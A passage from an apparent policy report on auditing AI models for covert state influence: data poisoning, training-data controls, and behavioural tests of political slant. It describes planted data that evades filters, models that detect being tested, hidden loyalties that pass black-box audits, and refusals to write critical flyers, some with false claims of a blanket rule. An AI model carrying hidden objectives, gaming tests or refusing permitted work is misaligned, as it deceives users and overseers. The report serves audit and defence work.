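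The standard defines unacceptable content with a list of 31 risks. Many of them, such as promoting terrorism or violating someone's privacy, would be uncontroversial elsewhere. But the first group, on "socialist core values", largely matches China's 2023 content rules and includes harm to the national image. An evaluator could count an accurate article about Liu Xiaobo's imprisonment as unacceptable on that basis.

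The test questions that a model should answer must cover subjects such as China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", so a provider cannot pass by making its model refuse to discuss them. If too many of the model's answers harm the national image, it fails the main test. This encourages providers to teach their models an approved account.

An audit's neutrality depends on its criteria. The Chinese standard uses contract checks, random samples and test questions to enforce the state's line, but an auditor elsewhere could use the same methods to look for undisclosed state influence. A fairer criterion for a sponsorship audit would be whether a government commissioned or paid for the text, regardless of its viewpoint. This would cover an accurate article that a ministry bought but exclude a hostile one that nobody paid for.

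The Chinese rules are not entirely public either. China has a companion standard for training data, and a draft is available in translation as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. The government issued the final version in April 2025, but translators at Georgetown University had not found a public copy of the full text when they published the draft. They also doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts of the main standard, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

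### Filters, logs and access controls

An auditor who arrives after training depends on the records that the provider kept. Banerjee and Aarne propose that providers control and document their data from the start:

- Filter the data for planted content, and test the filters by secretly adding known bad samples to see whether the filters catch them.
- Store the data where nobody can overwrite it, with copies in several places and regular checks that their hashes still match.
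- Require more than one person to approve any change to a dataset, and log every edit and filter.
- Record each web page's address and the time of collection, and for synthetic data record which model generated it.
- Examine data from outside vendors more closely than the provider's own.

If Alder had done all this, it could trace the 300 answers to Castor as soon as a journalist exposed the payment, remove them and retrain the model. The approval rule would also make it harder for one employee to secretly add material for a foreign government, though two employees could still do it together.

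Banerjee and Aarne expect companies to resist any of these measures that slow their work. They also suggest dividing knowledge of the filters among several teams so that no single insider knows how to get around them all, but admit that this could make the filters worse. They want the US government to write voluntary security standards and organise exercises in which security companies try to corrupt leading models.

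Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) compares three levels of protection. Under Plan A, a company keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data, examines the finished model for hidden aims, and prevents anyone from secretly replacing the model or its system prompt. Plan B leaves out the record of the data, and Plan C keeps only the examination of the model. The author suspects that leading AI companies were at Plan C in January 2026, and expects Plan B to be inadequate in the long run.

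Forethought calls this a rough research note and is not very confident in its conclusions. The note is mainly about future models that might secretly help someone seize power, a far more extreme danger than a slanted account of a border dispute. But the record in Plan A would be useful in both cases. A company could filter the data before training and also keep it, so that auditors could search it for the cause if the model later behaved oddly. A data audit is not enough by itself, because even if an auditor approved every document, an employee might still be able to replace the model trained on them with another one.

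### What an audit can miss

A slant can be spread across many ordinary documents. An auditor who read a few of the scripted articles that Waight and colleagues used to retrain Llama might see only routine news. The auditor could measure the overall balance instead. For each of eight policy issues, Ceron and colleagues counted the documents that supported a position (*S*) and those that opposed it (*O*), and calculated

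stance = (*S* − *O*) ⁄ (*S* + *O*).

The result ranges from −1, if every document with a view is opposed, to 1, if every one is in favour. The datasets' scores correlated strongly with the positions the models took, averaging 0.88. The study does not prove that the data caused those positions, but an auditor could calculate a score for each supplier and look more closely at any that stood out. If Castor's answers about the border region scored 0.9 and the other suppliers' were close to zero, the auditor would have a good reason to ask for Castor's bank records.

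The score alone would not prove that anyone had paid. In OLMo 3's larger fine-tuning set, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about six to one, and nothing in the study points to a sponsor. Conor Cruise O'Brien had the same difficulty with the magazine *Encounter*, whose political slant could not by itself prove that it had a sponsor.

Text generated by other models is even harder to audit. Banerjee and Aarne describe research in which one model passed a trait to another through text that had nothing to do with the trait, so someone reading the text would not have noticed anything wrong. The effect occurs only if both models come from the same base model, so a record of which model wrote each item would at least show an auditor which text is risky. The auditor would then have to examine that model as well as its text. Researchers have also disguised planted fine-tuning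 data so well that a language model could not filter it out even when told exactly what to look for.

Better filters offer limited protection because the datasets are so large. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that planted text making up just 0.00029 percent of the unfiltered data could still affect a very large model after a filter removed 99.9 percent of that text. A stricter filter would catch more, but it would also delete more harmless text, as TildeOpen's topic filter probably did.

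### Secrecy and the auditor's own interests

Providers can legitimately restrict access to their data to protect trade secrets and personal information. An auditor could work on the provider's premises and publish only the findings, much as a financial auditor does. It is harder to decide how much to reveal about the audit itself. Forethought suggests that companies may need to keep some details secret, because an attacker who can practise against an audit may learn how to pass it. But if the criteria are secret, the public cannot tell whether the auditor is overlooking a favoured government. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the definition of sponsored material and the pass mark, but keep secret which items the auditor will sample and how the detection software works.

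Some of the companies that have to pass the tests in China's standard helped to write them, including DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security also helped to draft the standard, whose tests protect the state's own image. Providers can carry out the checks themselves.

A private auditor chosen and paid by the provider would have a different conflict of interest, since it could lose the next contract if its report was damaging. A regulator could reduce that pressure by assigning the auditor and billing the provider. But a government-appointed auditor might be slow to look for its own government's money, and American officials have paid for hidden publicity at home, as the Education Department did with Armstrong Williams. The auditor's instructions would have to cover payments from every government, including the one that appointed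 it.

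## 2025–2026: Behavioural tests for a model that favours a state

A behavioural test judges a finished model only by its answers to chosen questions, so anyone with an account can run one, including universities, companies and journalists. An auditor needs the provider's permission or a legal order to inspect the training data. A single answer rarely shows whether a model favours a government, because a favourable answer might simply be correct. Testers therefore compare answers to questions that differ in one respect.

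### What testers compare

One method, used by Waight and colleagues, is to ask a model the same question in two languages. The facts are the same in both, so if the answers conflict, the tester can tell that something is wrong without establishing the facts. But a model that is equally slanted in both languages will pass.

Another method is to ask the same question about different countries, such as "Should I support the government of ___?", and compare the answers. This can detect a slant that appears in every language. The results are harder to interpret, though, because countries differ in ways that should affect the answer.

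A third method is to give the model a task instead of asking for its view. A tester might request a protest flyer or a rude poem about each of several leaders and count the refusals. Refusals are easy to recognise, and they directly affect users, who don't get what they asked for.

Testers can also compare models with each other. They put the same question to two models and ask a judge, who may be a person or another model, which answer is more favourable to a given state. To turn many such verdicts into a ranking, they can fit a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also suits sports results. Each language model *i* gets a score θᵢ, and the probability that the judge finds its answer more favourable than that of model *j* is

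P(*i* beats *j*) = e^θᵢ ⁄ (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ).

Suppose the judge prefers model A's answer to model B's in 75 percent of comparisons (odds of 3 to 1) and model B's to model C's in two-thirds (2 to 1). The formula then predicts that the judge will prefer A's answer to C's with odds of 6 to 1, or about 86 percent of the time. If the judge's verdicts on A and C differ greatly from that prediction, a single scale does not describe the models well.

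Messing used this method to compare nine models, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first in both English and Chinese. The scores have no fixed zero point, so adding 5 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The method can therefore show that one model is more favourable to China than another, but not whether either is too favourable.

### Tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. CAISI mostly tested the models' abilities and security, but it also found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

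The testers used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading party talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. "Four times as many" fairly summarises a real difference, but a reader might not guess from it that about 95 percent of V3.1's English answers contained no such match.

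That December, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This time it reported the average percentage of party talking points that a model's answers agreed with. Kimi scored about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and less in Spanish and Arabic, so an English-only test would have missed most of the problem.

The 26 percent is not comparable with DeepSeek V3.1's 12 percent, because CAISI added questions and talking points between the two tests. It therefore ran an older DeepSeek model through the new version and found that Kimi was about as censored as that model in Chinese. A regulator that wanted a pass mark would have to retest an older model each time it changed the questions.

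CAISI's later reports don't always include this test. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers ability and cost, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers ability, security and safeguards, but neither gives a result for state narratives.

The most detailed recent test comes from Vals AI, a private evaluation company. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes how the company asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions and scored them from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China). The Chinese models did not always repeat the party line. For example, when asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and referred to documentation by the United Nations, journalists and others.

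The Chinese models' answers also varied with the language and setting. They were more pro-China in Chinese than in English, and the gap was much wider than for the American models. They generally became less pro-China when the testers told them that a company in the United States was using them, or ran them inside software for coding agents. No single score can describe such a model, and a provider could accurately report a low one by testing the model in the setting where it is least pro-China.

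On some ordinary tasks, models, including OpenAI's newest image model, inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. A test made up entirely of political questions would not catch this kind of slant.

Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, got much worse results for Chinese models than CAISI did. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and judged only 17 to 41 percent of the answers balanced. In the rest, the models repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. Both results can be accurate, because CAISI counted agreement with particular talking points, whereas Aleph Alpha counted every answer that wasn't balanced.

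These tests are also useful to a company that builds on someone else's model, like the Ohio company with the Chinese open-weight model. *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official framing. Ozerov found that some fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen models were less pro-China than the originals, but that the original slant could still come through. The company would therefore need to test its finished product, because users could learn little about that product from the original model's score or the company's good intentions.

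### Flyers, limericks and refusals

The Oversight Board, an expert body that reviews Meta's content decisions, ran the largest published test of models' willingness to criticise leaders. Its report, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), covers ten models from six companies. The Board chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). In each place it picked four targets: a named leader, an office, an institution and the government as a whole.

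For every target, the testers made seven requests and repeated each one five times. Two were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three were for a yes-or-no opinion, and two involved violence. The testers made all the requests in English from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply, and collected 13,524 answers. Software classified the answers as refusals or compliance, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97 percent of a separate sample.

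On average, the models refused 14 percent of requests for critical material about the permissive group and 34 percent of those about the restrictive group. Rates differed widely between models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive group | Refusals, restrictive group |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
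| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the flyer all five times for Donald Trump and for King Charles, but never for Xi Jinping, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or the king of Thailand. Some of its refusals included the false statement that it could not make such material about any political leader. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king to a user in Australia. The Oversight Board stresses that the reasons a model gives are not a reliable account of why it refused. If a law or government request did cause a refusal, the company has to notify the user itself, because a notice from the model may be made up.

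Taiwan does not fit the pattern, because it strongly protects free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of requests about it, compared with 7.5 percent of requests about the other four permissive places. No Taiwanese law explains the difference. The model may have learned to treat anything close to the dispute with China as delicate, but nobody has tested this. The Board's breakdown of the Taiwan results contains an error. It lists a 25 percent refusal rate for Gemini 3 Flash, although the Board reports elsewhere that the model refused nothing. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 do match its totals.

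On the opinion questions, the models refused about 41 percent of the time for both groups. DeepSeek-V3 took the government's side in all 60 of the answers it gave about China. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84 percent of its answers about China but only 2 percent of those about Turkey. Turkey also punishes critics, so R1 wasn't simply siding with any government that does.

Other answers that looked favourable to a government may have reflected concern for the user's safety. Across all the models, 232 answers advised against protesting in one of the restrictive places. In 57 percent of these, the model's explanation mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent of similar answers about the permissive places.

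### How many answers are enough?

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model favours one particular state. The tester writes pairs of questions that differ only in the country, and a judge decides which answer in each pair is kinder. If the model has no preference, the state should win about half the pairs. The number of pairs needed to detect a true share *p* is

*n* = [(*z*₁ × 0.5 + *z*₂ × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) ⁄ (*p* − 0.5)]².

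Here *z*₁ depends on the false-alarm rate the tester will accept, and is 1.96 for a rate of 5 percent. The value of *z*₂ depends on how often the test should catch a real preference, and is 0.84 for 80 percent of the time. With these values, the tester needs 194 pairs if the model really favours the state in 60 percent of them.

A tester who doesn't know which state to suspect has to check all 195 or so. A 5 percent false-alarm rate would flag about ten of them even if the model favoured none. The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent by 195, which raises *z*₁ to about 3.66 and the number of pairs needed to about 500 per state, or nearly 100,000 in total.

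| True share of pairs won | Pairs needed, one suspected state | Pairs needed for each of 195 states |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 194 | About 500 |
| 55% | 783 | About 2,000 |
| 52% | About 4,900 | About 12,600 |

Software can generate and judge 100,000 pairs fairly cheaply. A tester could save more than half the work by running 194 pairs for every state and then retesting only the flagged states with new questions, but this would miss a few more real preferences. The bottom row is more worrying, because a sponsor might be satisfied with a slight preference across millions of conversations, and a slight preference is expensive to detect.

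The formula also assumes that every pair is independent, which repeated questions are not. The Oversight Board's 60 answers from DeepSeek-V3 about China came from 12 questions, each asked five times. If a tester asks each question *m* times and the answers have a correlation of ρ, then *n* answers are worth only

*n* ⁄ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five repeats and a correlation of 0.5, 500 pairs are worth about 167, which is fewer than the 194 that a single suspected state requires. New questions are more valuable than more repeats.

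The Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group, after allowing for differences between models, countries and targets. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 2.75 to 27, despite thousands of answers, partly because there were only ten countries. The data are good evidence that a gap exists but weak evidence of its size worldwide.

### What would a neutral model say?

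The sums above treat a 50–50 split as neutral. That may be reasonable when comparing Norway with Denmark, but not with North Korea. A model that described Norwegian and North Korean prisons in equally warm terms would pass the test and mislead its users. A tester who expects a different split has to specify it, and governments will disagree about what it should be.

Ozerov openly explains that Vals AI chose to count an answer as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, puts government authority first, or describes the Chinese government positively from a "Western liberal-democratic perspective". That standard is defensible, but a score of zero marks the midpoint of one outlook. A tester in Beijing would put the midpoint elsewhere, as is the case in China's national test bank.

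CAISI avoided some of this by counting only narratives it judged inaccurate or misleading. But a model that always mentioned China's poverty reduction and never its prisons could do well on such a test.

Developers have the same problem with domestic politics. The Oversight Board notes that Anthropic trains Claude to be "politically even-handed", and that the Claude models tended to answer opinion questions with facts or several perspectives instead of a yes or no. Anthropic's own test gives Claude pairs of requests from opposite sides of a political dispute and compares how well it helps each side, so the company doesn't have to decide who is right. This works well when both sides have many reasonable supporters, but if the dispute is about a government that jails its critics, an equally good defence of each side may be the wrong result. A model could also treat American conservatives and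 liberals identically and still favour the US government's account of a war over other accounts.

Grok 4 Fast took the authorities' side in 3 percent of its answers about the United States, 2 percent of those about China and 49 percent of those about Taiwan. It would have looked even-handed in a test that compared only the United States and China.

A tester could reduce the problem by inventing the facts. They could write a short news report in which one country's coastguard rams another's fishing boat, ask the model who was at fault, then swap the countries' names and ask again. Because the events are identical, any difference between the answers must come from the names. This test would isolate favouritism in the model's judgements, but it could not reveal what the model leaves out when it describes real events.

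How a test scores refusals can matter as much as its baseline. Suppose a model gives 10 pro-government answers and 30 critical ones and refuses 60 questions. Its score on the Vals AI scale is −0.2 if refusals count as zero, +0.4 if they count as pro-government, and −0.5 if they are left out. The model can therefore appear critical or supportive of the government because of a choice most readers would never notice. Vals AI lets readers switch between the three methods, which is good practice. The choice matters most for a model like DeepSeek's latest, which often refuses political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refuse and tend to endorse official positions instead.

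The format of the questions can also distort the result. When the Vals AI testers demanded a plain yes or no, scores changed, sometimes substantially, and the models were much more likely to recognise the test and reason about which answer the testers expected. A yes-or-no test is easy to score, but it may measure how a model behaves when it recognises that it is being tested.

### A slant does not name a sponsor

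Even a perfect test would measure only what a model does, not why. The Oversight Board could not determine why the models refused, but suggests that the causes may include patterns in the training data, later training and company policies about legal risk. Llama 4 Maverick refused every request for a flyer against Xi, but this does not show that China sponsors Meta. The model also refused every request for a flyer against the kings of Thailand and Cambodia.

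All four routes from a state to a model could produce the same score. The Board's test would not have detected some of them, because its staff used the models directly, without the system prompts and web search of the companies' own chatbots. Neither a payment to change a system prompt nor a site like the Hanover Institute's would have affected the results.

A model that has a sponsor can also pass the tests. Anthropic organised an exercise in 2025 that gives some idea of how hard such a model would be to detect. Researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams of auditors to uncover it. According to *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, an article from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, the auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data, and the team that could only question the model failed.

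Teams with the training data can search it for whatever taught the model its objective. Those with the weights can study the model's internal activity as it answers, and sometimes link a pattern in that activity to a particular idea. A team with neither has to guess which question will expose the objective. Real auditors would be worse off than any of these teams because they wouldn't know whether the model had a hidden objective, whereas the teams were asked to find one and so knew it existed.

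*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) examined narrower cases. It found that outside testers rarely detected a model's loyalty when they did not know which party it favoured, and that screening the training data did better.

Behavioural tests are therefore best at finding broad, open slants, which are also the most likely to have an innocent cause. A bad score could still justify asking a provider for contracts and data, but providers should not be exempt from a data audit because they scored well.

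### Who should do the testing?

Governments have the money and legal power to test models, but they are also interested parties. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The finding on Chinese Communist Party narratives may well be right, and the tests by Messing and Vals AI also support it. But the evaluation looked only for Chinese narratives, so it could not have shown an American model favouring the American government.

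The Foundation for American Innovation attributes this to incentives. The executive branch has good reason to look for a model that favours China or its own developer, and little reason to look for one that favours the president. It also has a lot of influence over the companies. The Pentagon signed agreements with four of them in 2025, each worth up to $200 million, and other departments control export licences for chips and bring antitrust cases. Officials might never need to ask, because a company that depends on them can guess what they would like.

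The way testing is organised partly supports this argument. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, says CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support the evaluation of AI during federal purchasing. A poor result from CAISI could therefore cost a company sales to the rest of the executive branch.

Another agency, the Federal Trade Commission, addressed bias directly in July 2026, when it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the premise speculative and contrasts it with the refusals that the Oversight Board had measured. An agency that enforced such a policy would have to decide which answers were distorted, and its judgment might resemble the administration's.

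The foundation wants Congress to assign the evaluation to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which answers to Congress, or to a new body with similar protection. The evaluator would test both the models that agencies use and ordinary commercial models, and publish the results where possible. The GAO's record is encouraging because it ruled against executive agencies over covert propaganda in 2004 and 2005. But Congress is not neutral about foreign AI, as the House committee's report on DeepSeek showed, so the GAO would need to choose its own questions.

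Private testers also have conflicts of interest. Aleph Alpha competes with the Chinese companies it tested. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds through a trust that Meta does not control, tested a Meta model, although it published an unflattering result. Developers know their own models best, but they also have the most to lose from a bad score.

Every tester has interests, but testers with different interests can check each other if they publish their scoring rules, the raw answers and most of their questions, keeping a few secret. It would also help if every test of favouritism included the tester's own country among those it swaps.

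Publication would not be enough to expose hidden loyalties, so Congress would also have to give an independent evaluator the right to examine weights and training data. Without that right, the evaluator would be in the same position as the team that failed in Anthropic's exercise.
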